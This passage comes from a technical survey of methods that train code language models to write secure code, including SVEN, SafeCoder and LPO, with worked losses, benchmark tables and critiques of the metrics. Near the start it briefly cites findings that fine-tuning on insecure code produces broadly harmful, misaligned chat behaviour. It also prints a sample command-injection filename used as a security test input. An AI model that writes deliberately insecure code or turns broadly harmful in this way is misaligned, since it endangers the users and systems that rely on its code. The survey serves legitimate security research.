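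Training a model to imitate the vulnerable versions makes its code less secure. With SVEN's vulnerable prefix attached, CodeGen-2.7B's secure rate fell to 36.8%. Giordani (2025) reports in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that Betley et al. (2025) found that fine-tuning chat models on insecure code also led to toxic and harmful answers on unrelated subjects, whereas fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code requested for teaching, did not.

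He and Vechev also tried simpler alternatives. Adding the comment "The following code is secure" to the prompt had no effect on security. They then fine-tuned the entire model on the training programs with such comments attached, but the model did not respond to the comments and could no longer write working code. Training the prefixes on about 19 times as many pairs, which had not been manually inspected, produced code that was less secure and less likely to work.

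### SafeCoder's masks and losses

SafeCoder changes the weights themselves, and He and colleagues showed that this need not ruin the model. One of their training examples asks for a Python function that generates a key for RSA, a widely used encryption method. The versions differ in one number:

```python
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)   # secure
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)   # vulnerable
```

Shorter keys are easier to break, and the recommended minimum is 2,048 bits. The flaw is CWE-326, inadequate encryption strength.

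SafeCoder first runs Python's `difflib` library on the two token sequences to find where they differ. If each number is a single token, the secure program's mask is 1 at `2048` and 0 everywhere else, and the vulnerable program's mask is 1 only at `1024`. (Some tokenisers split numbers into digits, which would spread the choice over several tokens.)

The training then applies a different loss to each program:

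```
L_sec = − sum over t of  m_t · log p(secure token t | request, earlier tokens)
L_vul = − sum over t of  m_t · log(1 − p(vulnerable token t | request, earlier tokens))
```

Here m_t is the mask value, so tokens with a mask of 0 drop out of the sum. L_sec is a masked likelihood loss, which falls as the secure token becomes more probable. L_vul is a masked unlikelihood loss, which falls as the vulnerable token becomes less probable. SafeCoder uses L_vul instead of SVEN's contrastive loss because SafeCoder trains only one model, and the contrastive loss needs a second, insecure version for comparison.

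Suppose that, just before the number, the model gives `2048` a probability of 0.3 and `1024` a probability of 0.6, and that training changes these to 0.9 and 0.05. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of `2048` | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability of `1024` | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| L_sec | −log 0.3 = 1.20 | −log 0.9 = 0.11 |
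| L_vul | −log(1 − 0.6) = 0.92 | −log(1 − 0.05) = 0.05 |
| Sum | 2.12 | 0.16 |

A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Any probability that `1024` loses can therefore go to any of the other tokens, so it is not redundant to raise the intended one as well. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves, and worked out how it moves the scores. Their formula, applied to the probabilities before training, gives the pushes below. A positive number raises a token's score, and the last row combines all the other tokens, which share the remaining probability of 0.1.

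| Token | Push from L_sec | Push from L_vul | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `2048` | +0.70 | +0.45 | +1.15 |
| `1024` | −0.60 | −0.60 | −1.20 |
| All others | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.05 |

On its own, L_vul would raise every alternative to `1024` in proportion to its current probability, including `512`, an even weaker key. L_sec directs most of the probability to `2048`. Once the probability of `1024` falls below 0.5, the two losses together push down every token except `2048`.

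L_vul pushes against the vulnerable token with a strength equal to that token's probability, so the push weakens as the model becomes less likely to choose the token. A team could instead reverse the sign of the ordinary loss on the vulnerable program, but then the push would not weaken in this way. The reversed loss is log *p*, which has no lower limit as *p* approaches zero, so training could keep reducing it long after the model had stopped making the mistake.

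In the RSA example, both losses act on the same prediction because the programs are identical up to the number. In `find_user`, the versions first differ where the secure query has a question mark and the vulnerable one has a quotation mark. After that point, L_vul applies to the string joining that follows the quotation mark, where the context already contains the unsafe choice. The prediction at the first difference therefore matters most. A repair that only adds code gives L_vul nothing to act on, because no token of the vulnerable program has a mask of 1. SVEN switches to whole lines in such cases, but SafeCoder's published method does not include this switch.

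### Why the losses ignore shared code

Besides saving effort, masks keep the two losses from conflicting on tokens that both programs share. Both RSA programs begin with the same import line. If the losses covered every token, training would raise the probability of that line as part of the secure program and lower it as part of the vulnerable one. For a shared token with probability *p*, the two losses add up to −log *p* − log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 0.5, so training would pull *p* towards 0.5 even if the model had rightly treated the token as nearly certain.

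Even without an unlikelihood loss, a model trained on such pairs learns mostly from the code they share. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, fine-tuned each of six models twice, once on the secure halves of SVEN's pairs and once on the vulnerable halves. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 86% to 96% of the changed weights moved in the same direction both times. The models had mostly learned to write code like the dataset's, whether it was secure or not. With a loss that emphasises the differing tokens, agreement fell to between 13% and 52%. That emphasis cannot explain the whole drop, because the loss also trains one model to prefer the secure program and the other the vulnerable one, which by design pushes their weights in opposite directions.

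Wang and colleagues took that loss from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*. In that paper, models trained on the differing tokens alone began to write incoherent code that did not parse, which an analyser can mistake for secure code. Hasan and colleagues therefore added an ordinary likelihood loss on the rest of the secure program. SVEN guards against the same problem by penalising drift from the original model, while SafeCoder uses ordinary instruction data.

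### Mixing in ordinary instruction tuning

SafeCoder adds its security pairs to a much larger set of ordinary requests and answers. For coding models, He and colleagues used 33,000 programming examples. For general-purpose models, they used 18,000 conversations between real users and models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They then trained on the combined set in a single run:

1. Draw a random example from the combined set.
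2. If it is an ordinary example, apply the standard loss to every token of the answer.
3. If it is a security example, apply L_sec + L_vul.
4. Repeat until the run has used every example, then make another pass (two passes for most models, five for CodeLlama).

The ordinary data outnumber the security data by 12 to 1 or 5 to 1, depending on the model. Each weight update combines 16 examples, so a typical update includes one to three security pairs and at least 13 ordinary answers. Mixing in this much ordinary data is probably why SafeCoder could update all the weights of its smaller models without the collapse that He and Vechev saw when they fine-tuned CodeGen on security data alone. For models with 7 billion parameters, He and colleagues trained LoRA adapters instead to save memory.

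SafeCoder also duplicates its rarest examples, such as the single mined repair of incorrect file permissions. In one test of that flaw, StarCoder-1B wrote secure code 32.3% of the time after ordinary instruction tuning, 29.5% after SafeCoder training without the mined data, and 81.4% after SafeCoder training with it. Repeating a single repair often enough can apparently teach a model to avoid a flaw, at least in a task much like the example.

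The mixing also distinguishes SafeCoder from SVEN. To compare the two directly, He and colleagues first gave StarCoder-1B and Phi-2 ordinary instruction tuning, then trained them on the security pairs with SVEN's penalty for drifting from the original model. They tried eight weights for the penalty, from 0.2 to 25.6. Larger weights preserved more programming ability but gave less security, while SafeCoder did well on both.

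The comparison used an adapted version of SVEN that updated all the weights and replaced the contrastive loss with the unlikelihood loss. These changes make the comparison more informative about how best to protect general skill. The results favour including ordinary tasks in security training over penalising drift afterwards.

Wang and colleagues needed 7 to 17 GPU hours to train each model with SafeCoder and less than one with SVEN, using the same type of GPU. Much of SafeCoder's training time goes on instruction tuning that a team might have done anyway. But SVEN's prefix made generation 14% to 24% slower, whereas SafeCoder left the speed almost unchanged.

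### Results on six models

He and colleagues tested SafeCoder on 60 scenarios. They wrote 42, with at least one for every combination of flaw and language in the mined data, and took the other 18 from SVEN. Training had therefore covered every tested flaw in the same language. Each model generated 100 programs per scenario. The team discarded programs that did not parse or compile and used CodeQL to check the rest for the target flaw.

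The table compares each original model with two tuned versions. Tuning used the same ordinary instruction data for both versions but added the security pairs for only one, so the difference between them comes from SafeCoder. HumanEval scores are for one attempt per problem.

| Model | Secure rate, original | Secure rate, ordinary tuning | Secure rate, SafeCoder | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, ordinary tuning | HumanEval, SafeCoder |
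|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% | 14.9% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% | 21.2% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% | 28.6% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% | 51.2% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.4% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% | 27.2% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

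SafeCoder gave every model a secure rate 21 to 30 points higher than ordinary tuning did. All six models ended close to 90%, despite differing in size and purpose. He and colleagues also tried asking for secure code in the prompt, using four finished chat and coding models of the time. A general request added 2 to 5 points, and a description of the exact flaw to avoid added 3 to 8.

The security gain seems to come with a small loss of programming ability, so He and colleagues are nearly right to call it "security-for-free". Compared with ordinary tuning, HumanEval scores fell for all six models, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. On MBPP, another set of short programming problems, CodeLlama lost 2.7 points, Phi-2 gained 5.6 and the others barely changed. General knowledge scores stayed within about two points of ordinary tuning. Phi-2's HumanEval loss is larger when measured against the original model,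 because ordinary tuning had already lowered its score.

After ordinary tuning, StarCoder-1B produced no secure programs in 15 of the 60 scenarios. SafeCoder raised the share of secure programs to 99% or 100% in 13 of these, which accounts for about three-quarters of the overall improvement. These 13 include path traversal in JavaScript, Ruby and Java, and cross-site scripting in JavaScript and Go. In another 23 scenarios, all programs were already secure after ordinary tuning. SafeCoder thus mainly switched the model from one usual way of writing specific pieces of code to another, rather than making its code more secure in general.

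Some of the habits changed in the wrong direction, as the RSA tests show. These figures are for StarCoder-1B:

| Task | Ordinary tuning | SafeCoder without mined pairs | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA key, Python | 83% | 82% | 100% |
| RSA key, Go | 54% | 81% | 24% |
| RSA key, Java | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Product search in an SQL database, Go | 81% | 100% | 5% |
| Password hashing, Python | 97% | 93% | 3% |

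The mined pairs probably caused the collapse in security on the three tasks, since the model did well on them when its training left those pairs out. The password result may reflect a repair that is right for one use of hashing, which turns data into a fixed-length code, and wrong for another. Replacing the broken MD5 algorithm with SHA-256 is a sound repair for checking a file, but SHA-256 is so fast that an attacker with stolen password hashes can test guesses in bulk. A model that learned the replacement without learning when to use it would write insecure password code. An average of 92.1% can include tasks on which security training did serious harm.

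### What each part contributes

To measure the value of each component, He and colleagues removed one at a time and repeated the training on StarCoder-1B and Phi-2.

| Training | StarCoder-1B, secure rate | StarCoder-1B, HumanEval | Phi-2, secure rate | Phi-2, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 62.9% | 20.4% | 69.9% | 48.3% |
| SafeCoder without mined pairs | 74.1% | 19.2% | 69.2% | 44.6% |
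| SafeCoder without masks | 79.9% | 20.1% | 80.3% | 47.1% |
| SafeCoder without the unlikelihood loss | 87.0% | 19.3% | 79.0% | 46.7% |
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1% | 19.4% | 90.9% | 46.1% |

The mined pairs mattered most. Without them, Phi-2 gained nothing over ordinary tuning, so careful loss design did not make up for narrow data.

Masks added 12 points for StarCoder and 11 for Phi-2. Despite the conflict over shared tokens, both models scored slightly higher on HumanEval when trained without masks than with the full method. The ordinary instruction data probably repaired any damage to their general programming ability, or the conflict affected only requests like those in the security set. The secure rate could miss some damage of this kind because it leaves out programs that do not parse.

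The unlikelihood loss added 5 points for StarCoder and 12 for Phi-2. StarCoder reached 87.0% without it, so most of its improvement came from learning the secure tokens rather than penalising the vulnerable ones. The table gives a single figure for each version and no range from repeated runs, so the difference between the two models may be partly due to chance.

### Limits of the two methods

SafeCoder works during instruction tuning. He et al. did not extend it to models that only complete code, or to assistants that have already been instruction-tuned and need repair. The second gap matters because many teams start from a finished open-weight assistant and do not have the data its developer used. They would need a substitute for the ordinary examples that protect the model's other skills. He et al. also left reinforcement learning to future work, and noted that making secure code more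 likely does not formally guarantee the security of any given program.

He and Vechev noted that SVEN preserves a program's behaviour only indirectly, by keeping each token's probability close to the original, and that one wrong token can still break the program. They suggested training on rewards from unit tests instead. SVEN also attaches the same prefix to every request, whether the task is a database query or a memory allocation, and they thought a prefix that depends on the prompt might be more accurate.

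Both evaluations measured security on one set of tasks and programming ability on another, so neither shows how often a single program is both secure and correct. Wang and colleagues measured that rate on six newer models. SafeCoder raised it by 3 to 15 points over the original models, while SVEN lowered it for one model. Both methods also helped much less with many flaws absent from their training data.

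## Scoring security and working code together

Since a function that does nothing counts as secure, a model can raise its secure rate without learning any defence. SVEN's developers left out programs that did not compile, but useless programs often do compile. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, attached SVEN's secure prefix to CodeGen-2.7B and asked for a function that pings a web address. In one answer, the model read the address into a variable and then wrote only comments about the arguments of the ping command. Another task was to delete a user's email address from a database. One of the model's answers ended with this query:

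```python
cursor.execute("SELECT ?", (email,))
```

The question mark placeholder keeps the address separate from the query, as in the secure version of `find_user`, but the query names no table and deletes nothing. SVEN's training raises the probability of secure tokens such as this placeholder, but does not include running the finished program to check that it works.

### What each rate measures

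Suppose a model writes *n* programs, of which *c* work, *s* have no target flaw, and *b* both work and have no target flaw. Then:

```
secure rate                   = s / n
working rate                  = c / n
joint rate                    = b / n
secure share of working code  = b / c

joint rate = working rate × secure share of working code
```

An invented example shows how differently these rates change. A model writes 100 programs, of which 60 work, 70 are secure and 40 are both. Half of the programs, chosen at random, are then replaced with empty functions.

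| | Original answers | Half replaced with empty functions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure rate | 70% | 85% |
| Working rate | 60% | 30% |
| Joint rate | 40% | 20% |
| Secure share of working code | 67% | 67% |

The secure rate rises by 15 points although the model has learned nothing. The joint rate falls by half, as it should. The secure share of working code rightly stays the same, because the programs that still work are as safe as before, but a report of this share alone would omit that the model now writes half as many working programs. The share can also rise when the model hasn't learned to write safer code. If training makes a model fail at database tasks, where it used to write injectable queries, its remaining working programs come from less risky tasks, and a larger share of them will be secure.

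The secure rate also depends on whether duplicate programs are counted. SVEN's published rate counts each distinct program once. Fu and colleagues point out that if a model writes ten valid programs, nine of them identical and vulnerable and one secure, this rate is 50%, even though a programmer who asks that model for code gets a secure program one time in ten.

### More than one attempt per task

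Many benchmarks report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. To estimate it, researchers generate *n* programs, count the *g* good ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of *k* programs includes at least one of them:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − g, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that every chosen program is bad. With 10 programs, 3 of them good, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five programs, and 21 of those include only bad ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

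The formula gives the working rate if "good" means that a program passes the functional tests. If the program must also pass the security check, it gives the joint rate, which Fu and colleagues call secure-pass@*k*. For security, the figure for one attempt is the most useful, because a programmer can run five answers to find out which ones work but not which are secure.

Fu and colleagues also define a version of the secure share of working code, which they calculate for each task and then average. A task with no working programs counts as zero. Suppose all ten programs for one task work and eight of them are secure, while none of the programs for a second task work. The secure share of all the working programs is 80%, but the average over the two tasks is 40%. Shares from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

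### SVEN on CodeGuard+

Fu and colleagues built a benchmark, CodeGuard+, with 91 tasks covering 34 CWEs in Python, C and C++. They took the tasks from older security test sets that had no functional tests, and rewrote many of them so that a test could check the result. For example, the instruction in one original prompt was to "unsubscribe" an email address. In the new version, it is to delete the address from the database, and the test checks that the address is gone. A vulnerable program can pass this test if it deletes the address. Two analysers, CodeQL and Sonar, then check the program for security flaws, and it counts as vulnerable if either reports one.

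The table compares CodeGen-2.7B with and without SVEN's secure prefix under two ways of choosing tokens. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the most probable candidates. Beam sampling develops several partial programs at once and keeps the more probable ones. The last column divides the joint rate by the working rate.

| Model and sampling | Secure rate, SVEN's definition | Working rate | Joint rate | Secure share of working code |
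|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, nucleus | 53.7% | 49.9% | 26.1% | 52% |
| With SVEN, nucleus | 71.9% | 43.0% | 29.1% | 68% |
| CodeGen, beam | 54.1% | 61.4% | 33.8% | 55% |
| With SVEN, beam | 67.4% | 55.2% | 36.3% | 66% |

With nucleus sampling, which the SVEN paper also used, SVEN raised the secure rate by 18 points but the joint rate by only 3. A larger share of the model's working programs were secure, but fewer programs worked, which cancelled most of the benefit. Switching the original model to beam sampling, without any training, raised its joint rate by 7.7 points, more than twice SVEN's gain. A comparison between a tuned and an untuned model therefore needs the same sampling method for both.

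On some tasks, SVEN does better than the original model on security alone but worse when the code must also work, which the averages don't show. One task asks for a web page that greets a user by name, which can introduce a cross-site scripting flaw. SVEN's secure rate on this task was 100%, against 22.8% for the original model, but only 4% of its programs were both working and secure, against 18% of the original model's. On 11 of the 33 CodeGuard+ tasks that cover the nine flaws in SVEN's training data, SVEN's secure rate was at least as high as the original model's but its joint rate was lower. The largest fall in joint rate, 74 points, was on the task that produced the `SELECT ?` query.

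### SafeCoder on CWEval

CodeGuard+ relies on analysers to judge security. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) instead runs each program on hostile input and checks what it does. Each of its 119 tasks has an insecure reference program, which confirms that a solution can contain the flaw, and a secure one, which confirms that a program can pass both the functional and the security tests.

They tested the CodeLlama-7B model released by SafeCoder's developers. Its working rate was 15.35%, about half the original CodeLlama's 30.77%, and its joint rate was 7.37%, down from 13.76%. The secure share of working code, which is the joint rate divided by the working rate, rose only from about 45% to 48%. On SafeCoder's own scenarios, CodeQL had rated 91.2% of the same model's programs secure.

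### Could the prompts or the ordinary tuning explain the fall?

The comparison tested one released model against a single baseline, the original CodeLlama. SafeCoder's version had received both ordinary instruction tuning and security training, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The prompts could also have caused the fall, because the original CodeLlama continues whatever text it receives, while the tuned version was trained on requests in a specific format.

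At first, the instruction tuning seems unlikely to have been weak, because SafeCoder's version of CodeLlama beat the original on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. So did a CodeLlama with only ordinary tuning, a control that He et al. included and CWEval lacks.

But HumanEval is in Python, and 94 of CWEval's 119 tasks are in C, C++, Go or JavaScript. The tuning may have improved one language at the expense of others. Outside programming, He and colleagues' ordinary tuning cut CodeLlama's score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 39.8% to 27.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the security examples gave a similar score, 28.6%. Some of the fall on CWEval could therefore come from the ordinary tuning, but only testing the control on CWEval could show how much.

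The evidence on prompts comes from a second run of CWEval. Li and colleagues tested the same released model for their Secure-Instruct study and found a joint rate of 7.1%, close to the 7.37% that Peng and colleagues found. The two groups' results for the original CodeLlama differed much more, at 8.9% and 13.76%. The size of the fall therefore depends mostly on the original model's score, and different prompts or sampling settings could easily explain why the two groups' scores for that model differ. In Li and colleagues' run, the fall was only 1.8 points, or about two tasks. With 119 tasks and one program for each, a joint rate near 10% has a standard error of almost 3 points, so this fall could be chance.

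The model also does poorly with SafeCoder's own prompt format. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, used the official prompt templates to have the released CodeLlama write ten programs for each of 67 Python tasks from CodeSecEval. Only 3.0% of the expected programs passed the tests, which cover both function and security. CodeQL rated 64.8% secure, counting as failures the 26.6% of cases where the model gave no answer. Among the programs the model did write, CodeQL rated about 88% secure, almost the same as on SafeCoder's original scenarios, so the usual scoring would have rated the model very secure even though it nearly always failed the tests.

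Tessa and colleagues did not run the original CodeLlama, so that result does not show that SafeCoder's training caused the failures. They also used code-completion tasks, although SafeCoder's developers designed it to answer requests, and they limited answers to 256 tokens, which may have cut some programs short. Their paper reports that 10.2% of programs passed both the tests and every analyser, which cannot be right if only 3.0% passed the tests, so the lower figure is safer to use.

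The re-tests give no sign that the released CodeLlama writes secure, working code more often than the original. They are weaker evidence that SafeCoder's method halves a model's ability to program, because the method raised the joint rates of the six newer models that Wang and colleagues trained. The damage may be specific to the older model, its ordinary training data or the way the testers prompted it.

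### Larger tests on five models

CodeGuard+ and CWEval are small. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) applied SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that leave the model unchanged to more than 2,300 Python tasks. Of these, 1,140 came from BigCodeBench, a general programming benchmark with its own tests. The other 1,201 came from SecCodePLT, a security benchmark for which they had a language model write test inputs. They counted a program as secure only if CodeQL, Bandit and a third analyser, Bearer, all found no security problems.

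SVEN and SafeCoder mostly lowered the joint rate on BigCodeBench. The final version of the study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, adds significance tests and reports the size of each difference in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). For example, another method cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's joint rate from 32.2% to 24.5%, a *d* of 0.17.

| Model | Fall in joint rate with SVEN (*d*) | Fall in joint rate with SafeCoder (*d*) |
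|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.10 | no significant change |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| StarCoder-1B | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.10 |

According to the paper's abstract, many techniques reduce performance by more than 50%. PromSec, a prompt-rewriting method, did so on Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, for example, but drops that large are not typical of SafeCoder. On Qwen2.5-Coder, the most capable 7-billion-parameter model of the three in the table, SafeCoder neither helped nor hurt.

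The results on SecCodePLT are less informative. Nearly every program fails the tests, so security training has little room to change the joint rate. Only two of the ten comparisons were significant, SafeCoder on CodeLlama and SVEN on Mistral. Even GPT-4o, a much stronger model, passed the tests on only 8.7% of these tasks, against 60.4% on BigCodeBench, and its joint rate was 4.0%. Dai and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the tasks, but the machine-written tests may instead require details that the prompts leave out.

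Dai and colleagues examined DeepSeek-Coder's programs on BigCodeBench to find out how the code broke. They started from tasks where the original model's program worked but contained a vulnerability. SVEN turned 47% of these programs into ones that passed the analysers but no longer worked, and SafeCoder 14%. The team then read the broken programs.

| What happened to the program | SVEN, 69 programs | SafeCoder, 20 programs |
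|---|---|---|
| The vulnerable code was gone, with nothing in its place | 52 | 12 |
| The output was nonsense, such as "task task task" | 6 | 0 |
| A vulnerability remained that the analysers missed | 2 | 5 |
| Other faults, such as a missing import | 9 | 3 |

SVEN also broke 59% of the DeepSeek-Coder programs that had been both working and secure, and SafeCoder broke 28%. Those programs contained no detected flaw to delete, so a general loss of programming ability seems a better explanation for these failures than the deletion of risky code. The percentages exaggerate the damage because they leave out tasks that the original model failed and the tuned model solved. Even a second run of the original model would turn some successes into failures if its sampling were random. The joint rates are the fairer measure because they include changes in both directions.

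### Static analysers and tests that run the code

The three analysers gave very different secure rates for the same programs. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder on BigCodeBench, the secure rate was 98.8% with CodeQL, 74.8% with Bandit and 65.4% with Bearer. Bearer flagged weak or broken cryptography 200 times, while CodeQL found only four flaws of any kind.

Dai and colleagues randomly selected 44 of the programs that Mistral generated with SVEN for SecCodePLT and judged them by hand. They also used two large language models to look for vulnerabilities. Their published counts cover 42 programs, 21 vulnerable and 21 secure, so the true secure rate was 50%. The last column gives the secure rate based on each checker's results.

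| Checker | Vulnerable programs found (of 21) | False alarms (of 21) | Secure rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 95% |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 88% |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 | 0% |

CodeQL raised no false alarms but missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. Llama caught all 21, but only because it flagged every program as vulnerable. Qwen reported that one program leaked sensitive information into a log, though the program did no logging. Bearer's estimate of the vulnerability rate was the most accurate, but partly because its false alarms offset some of its misses. Requiring all three analysers to pass a program, as Dai and colleagues did, catches more flaws but also produces more false alarms.

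Security training changes the kind of code a model writes, so a checker is unlikely to make the same errors on the tuned model as on the original, and a comparison between the two may be unfair. For example, a model that learns to produce one approved function call, or an empty function body, writes more code that the checker won't flag.

Human labels are not always clear either. One of Dai and colleagues' examples of a CodeQL miss is a program that runs a shell script supplied by the user:

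```python
result = subprocess.run(['bash', script_name])
```

The line that runs the script is labeled command injection because the program does not check the script for malicious commands. But the task was to run a script the user provides. Whether the line is a flaw depends on whether an attacker can choose the script, and the prompt does not include that information.

A test that runs the code has to settle such questions in advance, because its author must decide what the attacker controls and what counts as harm. Another program in the same study copies a spreadsheet with this line:

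```python
os.system(f'cp {original_location} {new_location}')
```

A security test could name the new file `copy.xlsx; touch hacked` and then check whether a file called `hacked` has appeared. If it has, the program must have run the command hidden in the file name. A functional test on the same program would catch a model that avoided the flaw by not copying the file.

Tests can also miss flaws, because they detect only the attacks that their writers thought of. A program can pass CWEval's test for one flaw and contain another. Tests may also reject a secure program that handles hostile input in an unexpected way, for example by raising an error where the test expects an empty result. CWEval has only 119 tasks, whereas Dai and colleagues could scan thousands of programs. An analyser is still useful for finding flaws that nobody wrote a test for, as long as people check a sample of its results.

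### Judging a claimed gain

These checks would catch most of the problems above:

1. **Compare with the right control.** Give a second copy of the model the same ordinary training without the security examples. Test both copies with the same sampling settings, using the prompt format that each one learned.
2. **Check function and security on the same programs.** Keep every answer in the denominator, including duplicates, empty answers and programs that do not compile.
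3. **Report the working rate, the joint rate and the secure share of working code for one attempt.** If the joint rate and the secure share both rise while the working rate holds steady, the model has probably learned to write safer code. If the joint rate rises only because more programs work, it has become a better programmer. If the secure share rises and the joint rate falls, the training has cost more than it gained.
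4. **Run security tests where they exist.** Otherwise use several analysers, including at least one that played no part in labelling the training data. Have people check a random sample from both models, including programs that the analysers passed.
5. **Look at individual tasks.** Read the programs on tasks where the secure rate rose most, since these are where deleted code and empty functions are likely to turn up, and list the tasks on which the joint rate fell.
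6. **Repeat the training and the test with different random seeds.** On a benchmark the size of CWEval, a difference of two or three points from a single run means little.

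## Training on preferences and rewards

SafeCoder applies separate losses to secure and vulnerable programs. Preference training uses a single loss that compares the two, so the model learns to favour the better answer to a request. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, and a program or another model scores them. Four such methods, LPO, ProSec, TSP and SecCoderX, report large security gains, but only SecCoderX tested whether the same programs also worked.

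### What ranking adds to imitation

Supervised fine-tuning on secure code trains a model to imitate good answers and never shows it a bad one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known preference method, uses both:

```
score(y) = log p(y | request) − log p_orig(y | request)
L_DPO    = − log σ( β · [ score(secure) − score(vulnerable) ] )
```

Here p_orig is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the secure answer while halving that of the vulnerable one. The scores then differ by log 4, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two changes, so it would fall by the same amount if the secure answer became half as likely and the vulnerable one an eighth as likely.

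DPO can therefore succeed by its own measure while making good answers rarer. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, illustrate this with three possible answers:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| One result with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The result with zero supervised loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

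In Yin and colleagues' experiments on small DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen models, DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answers, even when it followed supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning is enough when a checker can establish which answer is best, and they count security among such cases. But their argument concerns the requests in the training set, and a model may still benefit on new requests from having seen what to avoid.

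### When the two answers are nearly the same

Like supervised fine-tuning, ordinary preference losses provide much less signal when the two programs differ in only a few tokens. *TAB-PO* (2026) analyzes this problem for structured text such as annotations, but the reasoning also applies to code. Before the first difference, both programs contain the same tokens in the same context, so the effects of those tokens on the DPO loss cancel. After it, the contexts differ and the effects of shared tokens no longer cancel. For example, both versions of `find_user` end by calling `fetchall()`. DPO would make that call more likely after the secure query and less likely after the vulnerable one, which teaches the model nothing about injection.

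SimPO, a variant that needs no frozen copy, compares the average log-probability per token. In a 200-token program, increasing the probability of the one decisive token from 0.1 to 0.9 raises this average by only 0.011. Researchers who train models to write correct code have faced the same problem, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) describes several methods that concentrate the loss on error-prone tokens or regions.

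### LPO and the DiSCo data

Saqib and colleagues developed localized preference optimization (LPO), which adds SafeCoder-style masks to SimPO. They built its training set, DiSCo, by distillation, using a stronger model, GPT-4o, to write examples for smaller ones. They collected 534 security issues from MITRE's website and the documentation of CodeQL and Bandit, and listed 75 Python libraries prone to security problems. In each prompt, they paired an issue with a library and asked GPT-4o for a vulnerable program, a minimally changed secure version, a reason for each, and a short request that fitted both programs without mentioning the flaw.

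CodeQL and Bandit found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs GPT-4o had written. GPT-4o then revised its code using their findings, which cut the share to 12.7%. Three rounds of revision cut it to 9.4%, but GPT-4o added unnecessary defences, and a model trained on the result wrote working code less often. The team therefore kept the single round. DiSCo has 9,987 examples, all in Python, and covers 431 CWEs, compared with 25 CWEs in SafeCoder.

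This process never ran the programs. In the paper's example, the vulnerable version calls `requests.get` with a `context` argument, which the function doesn't accept, so the program would crash before making the insecure connection.

Training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write a "security thought" before the secure code, naming a likely flaw and explaining the fix. The second stage uses the LPO loss:

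```
Δ     = β · [ (1/|s|) · sum of m_t · log p(secure token t)
            − (1/|v|) · sum of m_t · log p(vulnerable token t) ]

L_LPO = − log σ(Δ − γ)  −  α · sum of (1 − m_t) · log p(secure token t)
```

The lengths of the two programs are |s| and |v|, and m_t is 1 where they differ. The first term falls as the secure tokens become more likely relative to the vulnerable ones, and γ sets the target margin. The second term is an ordinary likelihood loss on the rest of the secure program, which protects code quality. The formula printed in the paper applies this term to the changed tokens, but the paper's text and the version used by Wang and colleagues apply it to the unchanged ones. The security thought is the same for both programs, so the mask excludes it.

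The mask marks every difference, whether or not it matters for security. In the printed example, the secure version also gains a block that catches and prints errors, and LPO trains the model to prefer that too. On average, the mask covers 26% of a secure program in DiSCo, compared with about 9% in SafeCoder's mined data. The mask's breadth may be one reason the trained models sometimes added needless error handling.

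Saqib and colleagues tested Phi-2, CodeLlama-7B, Mistral-7B and StarCoder2-7B, and the table shows averages across the four models. The secure rate is the share of valid programs in which neither CodeQL nor Bandit found any problem, a stricter standard than checking for one target flaw. The last two columns give the share of ordinary coding problems solved at the first attempt.

| Training | SecurityEval | Asleep at the Keyboard | LLMSecEval | DiSCo test set | HumanEvalX | MBXP |
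|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
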